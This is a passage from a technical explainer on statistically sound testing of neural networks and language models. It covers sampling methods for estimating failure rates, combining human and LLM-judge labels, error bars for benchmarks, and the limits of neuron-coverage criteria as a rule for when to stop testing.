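The same tests support a much stronger claim about the system as a whole. If the 20 categories are equally common in use, the tester can pool the results, and the 95% bound on the overall failure rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. This bound holds even though the tester fixed the number of tests in each category instead of drawing all 6,000 at random, because proportional allocation is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure.

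To show a rate of 0.05% in every category, the tester would need nearly 12,000 passing tests in each, or about 240,000 altogether.

Pooling also gives too low a bound if the categories are not equally common. Suppose one category makes up 90% of use but received only 300 of the 6,000 tests, all of which passed. All the failures could lie in that category, so the tests bound the overall failure rate at about 0.9% instead of 0.05%.

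### Weighting each category by its share of use

Categories can also make an estimate of the overall failure rate more precise. In stratified sampling, the tester decides how many inputs to draw from each category and combines the results as

θ̂ = Σ pi · (fi / ni),

where pi is the category's share of use, ni is the number of tests in it and fi is how many of them failed. Suppose a tester labels 206 road-sign images from clear days, 65 in rain and 29 at night, and finds 0, 1 and 6 failures. The raw failure rate is 7/300, or 2.3%. The weighted estimate is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1/65 + 0.01 × 6/29, or 0.35%, which is close to the true 0.38%.

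The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For stratified sampling it is

√(Σ pi² · θi(1 − θi) / ni).

Neyman allocation, the most precise way to divide the tests among categories, gives each one a number of tests proportional to pi · √(θi(1 − θi)). A category gets more tests if it is common or if its results are hard to predict. A category where every input passes would need none. For the road-sign classifier, the rule gives the 206, 65 and 29 tests used above. The table compares this allocation with other ways of using 300 labels. As before, the last column is for a classifier that fails on 0.4% of clear-day images and on 0.1% of the others.

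| Method | Clear day | Rain | Night | Standard error (percentage points) | If clear days are worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 270 | about 27 | about 3 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Proportional allocation | 270 | 27 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Equal allocation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Most precise for the original rates | 206 | 65 | 29 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Random sampling would need about 660 labels to match the precision of the best allocation of 300. Even with that allocation, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points, which is large relative to a failure rate of 0.38%.

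Proportional allocation helps so little because it removes only the variance between categories, which is about a tenth of the total in this example. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* explains this with the law of total variance, which states that the variance of the results is the average variance within the categories plus the variance between the categories' averages. To do better, the tester has to find categories that separate passes from failures more sharply, or move tests to the categories where results vary most.

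To move tests between categories, the tester has to guess the failure rates, which are what the tests are meant to measure. The guess can come from an earlier version of the system, a small first sample or the model's confidence scores. A wrong guess may make the estimate worse than one from random sampling. For example, a tester who expects trouble at night when it is actually on clear days gets a standard error of 0.40 points instead of 0.35. Proportional allocation is never less precise than random sampling, so it is again the safe choice for a tester who knows nothing about the failure rates.

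The true failure rates are unknown, so the tester also has to estimate the standard error from the results. In the sample with 0, 1 and 6 failures, the formula gives 0.16 points instead of 0.24. No clear-day image failed, so the formula uses a failure rate of zero for clear days. But 206 passing tests only put an upper bound of 1.4% on that rate, and a rate that high would add 1.3 points to the overall failure rate.

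### Drawing doubtful inputs more often

Instead of setting a number of tests for each category, a tester can give every input its own chance of selection. Suppose there are N unlabelled inputs from real use, and each draw picks input i with probability πi. The tester makes n draws and calculates the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator,

θ̂ = (1/(nN)) · Σ zi/πi,

where the sum runs over the drawn inputs, and zi is 1 if the system fails on input i and 0 if it passes. If all inputs are equally likely, πi is 1/N and the formula gives the ordinary share of failures. An input with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much. The estimate is right on average as long as every failing input has some chance of selection.

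If a tester could draw only failing inputs, each with the same probability, every sample would give the exact failure rate, but this would require knowing the failures beforehand. A common substitute is to make πi, the probability of drawing input i, proportional to 1 minus the model's confidence score.

Sampling images in proportion to the model's doubt is risky when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the average doubt over all images is 0.01. A failing image with a doubt of 0.5 is fifty times as likely as average to be drawn, so it counts as only 0.02 of a failure. A failing image with a doubt of 0.001 has a tenth of the average chance, so it counts as ten failures. In a sample of 300, that image would add 3.3 percentage points to the estimate. Most samples miss such images and underestimate the failure rate, while a few include one and greatly overestimate it.

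The correction also depends on knowing the selection probabilities. A tester who inherits a partly labelled test set may not know why those examples were labelled. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) tried three ways of estimating the missing weights from the examples themselves. Choosing examples for a purpose, such as resolving the model's uncertainty, strongly biased the measured accuracy, and the estimated weights corrected this only in part. One of the three methods had no effect when the labelled examples were those the model was least sure about. It is much easier to record the selection probabilities when choosing the tests.

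### Sampling methods for neural networks

Researchers have adapted these ideas to testing networks when unlabelled inputs are plentiful but labels are few. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* tried stratifying inputs by confidence score. It gave 20% of the labels to the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, 40% to the next 10% of inputs and 40% to the lowest 10%. On properly trained digit networks, the variance of the estimate was 20–38% of the variance under random sampling. On networks trained with two digits' labels swapped, the variance was about three to four times as high as under random sampling.

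The study's main proposal, cross-entropy sampling, therefore avoids confidence scores and uses the values of the units in the network's last hidden layer. It divides each unit's range of values into 20 sections and records what share of all the unlabelled inputs falls in each. The method starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that makes the sample most like the full set, and repeats this until the sample is large enough. For each unit, it measures the likeness by the cross-entropy

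−Σ P(s) · log Q(s),

where P(s) is the share of all inputs in section s and Q(s) is the share of the sample. This is smallest when the two sets of shares are equal. The tester labels the finished sample and counts every input equally.

Across 20 experiments, the variance of the method's estimate was between 38% and 71% of the variance under random sampling. Since the variance of an estimate from a random sample is inversely proportional to the sample's size, the method needed 29% to 62% fewer labels than random sampling for the same variance. The saving was smallest for the most accurate network, which classified 98.7% of the images correctly. The method also worked on the networks with swapped labels.

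*Operation is the hardest teacher* presents DeepEST, a method designed to use the same labels both to estimate accuracy and to find many failures. DeepEST picks the first input at random. If an input looks suspicious, for example because the network's confidence is below 0.7, later draws favour other suspicious inputs. On average, one draw in five is still purely random, so every input keeps some chance of selection. A version of the Hansen–Hurwitz formula corrects the estimate for the unequal chances.

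The researchers compared DeepEST with random sampling on five networks, using 200 labels and repeating each test 30 times. One version of DeepEST used confidence alone, and another combined it with the input's distance from the training data. In the table, a precision above 1 means a smaller average squared error than random sampling.

| Network's accuracy | Failures found, random | Failures found, confidence | Failures found, combined | Precision, confidence | Precision, combined |
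|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (digits) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 98.7% (digits) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| 93.6% (photographs, 10 classes) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 80.7% (photographs, 10 classes) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70.5% (photographs, 100 classes) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The confidence version found by far the most failures, but its estimates were less precise than those from random sampling on every network. The combined version found fewer failures, and its estimates were more precise than random sampling's on three of the five networks. With only 30 repetitions, ratios between about a half and two could be due to chance, so only the gains in precision on the two digit networks and one of the photograph networks are clear.

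The same study shows that a small random sample reveals little about an accurate network. For the network with 99.1% accuracy, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, so each gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. This is to be expected, because a random sample of 50 images, the smallest size in the study, has a 62% chance of containing no failures at that accuracy.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) reported a larger comparison, with results less favourable to the same researchers' earlier method. They tested eight sampling techniques on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, using labelling budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, for 33,000 runs in total. Some techniques divided the inputs into ten groups by confidence or by how unusual they looked, some gave inputs unequal chances of being selected, and one did both.

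Six of the eight techniques estimated accuracy about equally well. The two that did worse were DeepEST and a technique that chose a group with unequal probability and then an input within it. The latter sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates when it sampled an input that the network got wrong with high confidence, and on some networks its best estimates came from 50 or 100 labels instead of 800. Stratified sampling with an approximate Neyman allocation was among the best three techniques in 22 of 24 comparisons of estimates, and plain random sampling in 12. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, so the ranking overstates the advantage of stratified sampling.

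The ranking of the methods changed when Guerriero and colleagues counted the failures each one found. With 200 labels on the digit networks, and confidence scores guiding the choice of inputs, DeepEST found an average of 81 failures, simple unequal-probability sampling 70 and stratified sampling 38. Random sampling found 15. So dividing the inputs into groups helped estimation more than it helped find failures. Simple unequal-probability sampling was the best compromise, ranking in the top three in 23 of 24 comparisons that considered both aims.

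Cross-entropy sampling gave mixed results. It did well on the steering networks, although the paper's text says it was never among the best three for estimation. On photographs with 100 classes, its error for two of the three networks was smallest with 100 or 200 labels and grew with larger samples. This suggests its samples were not fully representative, since the error of an unbiased estimate should shrink as the sample grows. So the earlier saving of about half the labels may not hold for other networks.

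Asgari and colleagues ran several of these techniques, including stratified sampling and DeepEST, on their code models. The best technique again varied between models, so random or proportional sampling is a sensible default for a tester with no pilot results.

### Combining people's labels with a machine's judgements

A language model can judge thousands of answers for the price of a few human labels, but its verdicts contain systematic errors. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), such judges tend to give uniform verdicts and avoid extreme ratings. Using more machine verdicts reduces the random error in an estimate but doesn't remove this bias.

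Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. If the machine judges N answers and people also judge n others, the estimate is

θ̂ = (share of the N answers the machine calls wrong) + (average of y − m over the n answers),

where y is 1 if people call an answer wrong, m is 1 if the machine does, and both are otherwise 0.

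Suppose the machine labels 12% of 10,000 chatbot answers as wrong. On another 300 answers, people label 45 as wrong and the machine labels 33. The machine's count is too low by 12 in 300, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 16%. If the human and machine labels differ on 18 of the 300 answers, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The 300 human labels alone would give a rate of 15% with a standard error of 2.1 points, and the tester would need about 620 human labels to match the combined estimate's standard error.

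*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines. The standard formula does not apply directly because people rate single documents, while the score describes a whole list of results. The paper points out that developers can use an imperfect LLM judge without improving it first.

Another approach corrects for the machine's errors. The tester estimates how often the machine rejects wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, then uses these two rates to adjust its overall rejection rate. Suppose that in the example the machine rejected 30 of the 45 wrong answers and 3 of the 255 right ones. Adjusting its 12% rejection rate then gives an estimated failure rate of 16.5%, close to the other result. For both methods, the answers that people judge must be a random sample of the same kind as the rest.

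The benefit nearly disappears when failures are rare. In the simple form above, machine verdicts reduce the variance only if the machine judge and people disagree less often than the system fails. For the chatbot, they disagree on 6% of answers and the failure rate is about 15%, so the method helps. For the road-sign classifier, they would have to disagree on fewer than 0.38% of images, and few machine judges agree with people that closely.

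### Related questions in benchmarks

Developers often test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats these questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary set of similar ones. The standard error then describes how much the score would change with other questions of the same kind. It doesn't measure whether such questions resemble real use.

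The usual formula assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text or translate one question into many languages. A model that misunderstands the text may get all its questions wrong. To allow for this, Miller adds a term to the variance for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (si − s̄)(sj − s̄),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, si is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions within a group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

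Miller compared the two formulas on real results. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the benchmark was only as informative as about 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H.

A tester who plans a benchmark can predict this loss. If every group has m questions and the correlation between two questions in a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

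1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A test set with 30 road-sign images from each of ten video clips has a design effect of 6.8 if ρ is 0.2, so its 300 images give about as much information about the failure rate as 44 independent images.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions on a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and changes the names and numbers. The standard deviation of the model's score from sample to sample was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

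The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so the formula predicts that the standard deviation grows by a factor of 2.77. The actual factor was 3.52 on problems that Qiu had not used to estimate the correlation. The prediction was too low because the samples with 100 templates included a large share of the available templates, so they varied less by chance. Allowing for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

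Programming tasks from the same project were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, which draws 500 tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

With very few groups, the tester can't measure the correlation from the test results. Qiu calculated the intervals by resampling whole projects, a standard technique for grouped data. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, these intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with a single project they never did. The ordinary intervals, widened using a correlation from earlier evaluations, contained it 94–95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that Miller's formula gave unreliable intervals for small benchmarks.

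### Repeated answers and paired comparisons

Part of the uncertainty in a language model's score comes from the choice of questions and part from the randomness in its answers. Averaging K answers to each question divides the random part by K but leaves the rest unchanged. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance with K answers is then

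(1 + 2/K)/3

times the variance with one. Two answers per question reduce it by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Twice as many questions with one answer each would halve it, for the same number of answers as two per question.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent tests, so the tester must average them before calculating the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluating language models, includes calculations for repeated answers and related questions.

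Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it varies its words, to remove the randomness from its answers. In a true-or-false version of his example, a model at zero temperature always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. This triples the variance due to the choice of questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The test also measures a different system from the one people will use, unless they use it at that temperature too.

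Comparing two systems on the same questions removes some uncertainty, because both tend to fail on the same ones. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. The classifier in the earlier example fails on 38 of 10,000 images before retraining and 30 afterwards. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a standard error of about 8 failures for the difference, which is as large as the improvement. If retraining corrected eight failures and introduced none, comparing the results image by image reduces the standard error to about 3, and the improvement is probably real. If it corrected 38 failures and introduced 30 others, the standard error remains about 8, and the classifier may be no better than before.

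## Coverage as a rule for when to stop

A confidence bound needs labelled results, and labels cost money. Programmers often use a cheaper rule and stop testing once their tests have executed a large enough share of the code. Since 2017, researchers have looked for a similar measure for neural networks. It would depend only on what happens inside the network, so a tester could calculate it before anyone has labelled an input.

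A coverage measure starts from a criterion, a rule that lists what a test set should exercise. For statement coverage, the list is the program's statements. If no test executes a statement, no test can reveal a fault in it, so the tester knows the test set is incomplete. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are sufficient, because a test can execute a faulty statement without revealing the fault. For example, a line that divides distance by time works when the time is two hours and fails when it is zero, so a single test can cover the line and miss the fault.

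### What an inactive unit shows

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual argument for applying statement coverage to neural networks. The more statements the tests cover, the more likely they are to find a fault, and in a network, unit activity takes the place of statements. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage.

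However, a network calculates every unit for every input. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero is inactive, but it has still run, and the network still uses its zero in the calculation. A unit that responds to blue should output zero when the image shows a stop sign.

If a unit is inactive in every test, the results would have been the same whatever weights the next layer applied to its output, because zero times any weight is zero. In this narrow sense those weights are untested, like a line of code that never ran. This holds only if "active" means any output above zero. Many studies set a higher threshold, such as 0.5, so a unit with an output of 0.4 counts as uncovered even though it affects the answer.

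The result is also hard to act on. A programmer who finds an unexecuted line can read the condition above it and write a test that meets the condition, or see that no input can. The programmer can't do this for an uncovered unit, because it has no readable condition. Kexin Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), ran a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits through three networks and covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units. These percentages don't show whether the remaining units need an unusual digit or would stay below the threshold for every digit anyone could write.

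### The main criteria in a network with three units

A tiny network shows how the criteria work. Its inputs are an image's redness and brightness, both measured relative to an average image. Unit 1 computes redness plus brightness, unit 2 redness minus brightness, and unit 3 brightness minus redness. Each unit outputs zero if its value is negative. The network adds the outputs of units 1 and 2, subtracts that of unit 3, and reports a stop sign if the result is above zero.

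| Image | Redness | Brightness | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh stop sign on a clear day | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | right |
| Blue parking sign | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | right |
| Stop sign in glaring sun | −1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 | wrong |

Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of 0.5, the fresh stop sign covers two of the three units, and the parking sign covers the third. Coverage is now 100% and both tests have passed. A tester who stopped here would miss the failure on the image with glaring sun, and adding that image would not change the coverage.

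DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, measures each unit's output in more detail. The tester first records each unit's lowest and highest output on the training data. K-multisection neuron coverage divides this range into k equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the tests reach. Suppose every unit ranged from 0 to 4.2 in training and k is 3, so the three units have nine sections in total. The first two images reach six of them, or 67%. The stop sign in glaring sun reaches no new section, because the outputs of units 1 and 2 fall in sections already covered and unit 3's output of 5 is above the range.

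Strong neuron activation coverage counts such cases. It is the share of units that at least one test drives above their highest output in training, and the third image raises it from zero to one-third. Neuron boundary coverage also counts outputs below a unit's lowest output in training. The units in this network can't go below zero, and they already reached zero in training, so no test can cover their lower regions. DeepGauge also includes top-k neuron coverage, the share of units that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

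Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo compared tests with the training data in a different way in 2019. Their measure, surprise adequacy, describes how much a network's unit outputs for a test input differ from those for the training inputs. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the nearest training input in the class that the network predicts and calls the distance a. The distance from that training input to the nearest one in another class is b, and the surprise is

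a / b.

Suppose the fresh stop sign and the blue parking sign are the only training images. The network misclassifies the stop sign in glaring sun as some other sign, so its nearest neighbour is the parking sign, at a distance of √(3² + 0² + 3²), or 4.2. The parking sign is 4.9 from the fresh stop sign, which makes the surprise 0.87. A slightly duller stop sign with outputs of 3, 3 and 0 has a surprise of only 0.29. A second version of the measure estimates how densely the training data fill the region around the test input, and gives a higher surprise where the data are sparser.

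Surprise coverage turns these values into a criterion by dividing the range between two limits into equal sections and measuring the share of them that the tests reach. With ten sections between 0 and 2, the two stop signs cover 20%. The upper limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of road signs.

In 2018, Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, a strict rule for testing critical aircraft software. If an alarm should sound when a plane is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays the same. Sun and colleagues treated the units of one layer as the conditions and a unit in the next layer as the decision. For each such pair of units, their sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which both units switch on or off while the rest of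 the first unit's layer stays the same. Three related criteria cover the size of a change in value as well as a change of sign. Two ordinary photographs rarely differ in just one unit of a layer, so the tester needs a solver to construct suitable inputs, which takes too long for large networks.

By 2025, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* listed nearly fifty coverage criteria for ordinary feedforward networks alone. According to the survey, one of the conditions testers use for ending the search for new inputs is reaching a preset level of coverage.

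### Whether higher coverage means more failures

In the early experiments supporting these criteria, researchers measured the coverage of some ordinary test inputs, added the same number of adversarial inputs, and found that coverage rose. But almost any new input can raise coverage. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this on a network that classifies photographs. The first 5,000 ordinary images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

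They therefore kept the number of tests fixed. They took nine combinations of a network and a dataset, covering photographs, speech and steering. For each combination they used up to four ways of generating adversarial inputs, making 29 cases in all. For each case they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs, and counted a correlation of 0.4 or more as at least moderate.

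K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in one of the 29 cases, a weak positive correlation in six, no significant correlation in nine and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage was the best of the five structural measures, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five cases and a negative correlation in three. For one steering network, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99 with the share of images with a partly blocked view, so sets with more of these difficult images appeared less thorough.

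Chen, Yan and colleagues drew the same general conclusion when they replaced the share of adversarial inputs with the share of inputs the networks got wrong. The second share is closer to what a tester wants to know, because a network can get an adversarial input right and an ordinary one wrong.

Surprise coverage did better. Its density-based version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations, and its distance-based version did so for two of the seven to which it applied. But these results depended heavily on the upper limit. When the researchers lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, one correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for the digit-recognition network, and another fell from 0.71 to −0.86 for one of the photograph networks. Nobody had published guidance on setting the limit, so a tester could get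 either result.

Deliberately raising coverage can make tests worse. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure for testing networks. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that increasing coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even correlate negatively with finding faults. The three-unit network suggests how this could happen. An absurdly bright image drives units 1 and 3 far above their training range, so a program that searches for higher coverage can raise it by producing images that no camera on a car would record.

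A low correlation with failures isn't enough to reject a coverage criterion, however. Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, one test that exposes a fault usually covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass. A test set of only rare, difficult inputs may reveal many failures and still leave most of the system's behaviour untested. They think researchers should judge a criterion by how coverage changes between test sets that detect more or fewer faults, whether real or deliberately inserted, or by how well the criterion guides a test generator. No comprehensive collection of real faults in networks exists yet, so researchers have to use inserted ones.

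### A criterion without thresholds

The thresholds and section counts in these criteria are arbitrary, and they reduce a continuous output to a few boxes. In 2023, Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which avoids both. It measures how widely each unit's output varies across the tests, and how the outputs of different units vary together. For a layer with m units, the value is

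NLC = (1/m²) · Σ |cov(i, j)|,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of units i and j in the layer, including each unit paired with itself. The covariance cov(i, j) is the average product of the two units' deviations from their own averages, and the covariance of a unit with itself is its variance. The value for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

NLC can fall when the tester adds tests. Kim and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs +10 and −10 in two tests, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Similarly, in the three-unit network, the fresh stop sign and the parking sign give an NLC of 1.78. Adding the stop sign in glaring sun, the only image the network gets wrong, reduces it to 1.58.

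Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed leaving out any test that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the value stays at 100, because +5 and −5 would lower it and are left out. If +5 and −5 come first, the value rises to 25, and adding the other two tests takes it to 62.5, which is 37.5% lower than in the first order.

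To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard sets of test images 20 times each and ran them through three networks. On the smaller and simpler images, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A tester comparing two versions of a test set could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

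They also found that the final layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the value reflects very little of what happens in the other layers. Reporting each layer separately, as programmers report coverage for each file, would avoid this, but then one test set may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

The sum of covariances also discards information. Suppose that three units each have a variance of 4. In one test set, unit 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, and units 1 and 3 have a covariance of 0. In another, units 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and the other pairs have a covariance of 0. NLC is the same for both. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They acknowledge that it takes longer to calculate and doesn't solve the problems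 of falling values and dependence on order. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also based their measure of test set diversity on a determinant.

They argue from this case that a coverage measure needs three properties. It must never fall when someone adds a test, it must not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum, so that a tester can tell how much is left to cover. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria have all three because they count boxes. NLC has no maximum, and its original and repaired versions each lack one of the other two properties.

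A stopping rule needs these properties, but they are not sufficient. For example, the number of tests divided by 1,000 and capped at 1 never falls, ignores the order of the tests and has a maximum, but reaching that maximum shows only that someone has run 1,000 tests. A tester who wants to stop at full coverage also needs a reason to think that few failures remain.

### Coverage in language models

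Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used neuron coverage, three DeepGauge criteria, both versions of NLC, and a newer criterion based on causal links between units. Varying the thresholds and section counts gave 11 settings for each of BERT, T5 and Llama-2, or 33 in total. Each unit in a transformer produces a separate output for every word or part of a word, so they averaged these outputs over the whole text. As a result, a unit that responds strongly to a single word may appear inactive.

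The experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. Changing letters or words produced 5,000 variants that left the model's answer unchanged and another 5,000 that made it wrong. If coverage reflected errors, the second group should have raised it much more than the first. In the results section, the harmless variants raised coverage by an average of 0.046 and the ones that caused errors by 0.048, where full coverage is 1 for most of the criteria. The paper's abstract gives the extra coverage from errors as 0.32%, and one passage in the results gives 0.28%. About half of the 33 differences were statistically significant, so errors probably have some effect of their own, but it is far too small for a tester to use.

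The criteria were much more useful for identifying varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts, one the same size as the original set and one larger. As they expected, coverage was highest for the originals and lowest for the smaller set of copies in 26 of the 33 settings. In a similar experiment, they compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 divided equally between two categories. Coverage followed the expected order in 30 settings.

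Larger sets of texts tend to have higher coverage, which accounts for part of each ranking. In the published comparisons at equal size, the originals had higher coverage than altered copies in 30 of 33 settings and tied in the other three. Texts from two categories had higher coverage than texts from one in 31 settings and tied in two. Most of the ties came from BERT, which reached 99.9% or 100% neuron coverage at low thresholds, leaving little or no room for a more varied set to score higher.

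Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the first of these experiments, which Yuan and colleagues had earlier used for images. Noisy copies of 100 images may look repetitive to a person but can still produce varied activity in a network. The distribution of unit outputs for copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed very little from that for the full set, while the distribution for copies of 100 similar images differed about 200 times as much. So a criterion that scores the copies highly isn't necessarily wrong. The more serious limitation for a tester is that these contrasts were extreme. Anyone could see, without measuring anything inside the network, that thousands of copies of a few texts make a poor test set.

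### Using coverage to create and select inputs

Supporters of coverage also use it to guide a program that generates tests. The program repeatedly alters existing inputs. It records the altered inputs that cause failures, keeps those that increase coverage for further changes, and discards the rest. Repeating this should lead the program towards behaviour that earlier tests haven't reached.

Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The table shows how many of the new texts changed a model's answer.

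| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

The share of successful texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45% with all three criteria, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. This matches the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which the results don't support. Chance could easily account for the 15 extra texts found with neuron coverage alone, but the gains from the other criteria are probably real.

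Whether the guidance is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes, as it did in Böhme and Paul's comparison of systematic and random testing. At the unguided rate, a program would need about 12,900 attempts to find 2,045 successful texts, so guidance is worthwhile only if it takes less time than running about 2,900 more random attempts. For translation and summarisation, which produce longer outputs, guidance by all three criteria took more than two hours.

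Coverage could also help testers choose which inputs to label. A tester with a large collection of unlabelled texts and money to label a few could pick a set with high coverage, hoping it represents more categories than a random set would. Ren and colleagues suggest this based on their results on category balance, but they didn't test whether it saves labels.

In 2023, Swaroopa Dola, Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa proposed input distribution coverage, which measures the variety of the test inputs without using the network under test. They use a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the input from them. The tester treats these numbers as learned features of the input and measures how many combinations of feature values the tests include, as in combinatorial testing of named properties such as weather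 and light.

If the tester divides each feature into five ranges, for instance, covering every pair of ranges takes at least 25 images. The tester doesn't have to think of the properties beforehand or label any images to measure coverage. But it may be impossible to tell what an uncovered combination looks like, and the autoencoder may fail to capture a small detail that matters to the classifier, such as a few unlit lamps on an electronic sign.

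Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection and complements measures taken inside the network. There is therefore more reason to use it than neuron coverage to find which kinds of input are missing. But testers can't use a correlation between coverage and the number of faults found to work out how many faults remain when coverage reaches its maximum.

### Whether full coverage is a reason to stop

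With neuron coverage, the threshold the tester chooses in advance largely determines when testing will reach the coverage target. The table shows the coverage that Ren and colleagues measured at three thresholds, using the same 5,000 texts per model.

| Threshold | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |

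A tester who aims for 95% neuron coverage of Llama-2 has reached the target at the lowest activation threshold but is far from it at the highest. The definition of neuron coverage gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another. A finer criterion doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because the tester still has to decide how many sections to divide each neuron's output range into.

Full coverage can also come much too early. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage was complete. If 25 inputs drawn at random from real use all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 11.3%, regardless of how many neurons they cover.

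Coverage of learned features can reach its maximum almost as quickly. Kim and colleagues applied one such method to a standard set of 10,000 photographs, which it sorted into 40 groups of similar images, so 40 images, one from each group, were enough for full coverage. These images were not a random sample, because each group supplied one image whether it made up 10% of the photographs or 1%. Even if they had been, 40 passes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 7.2%.

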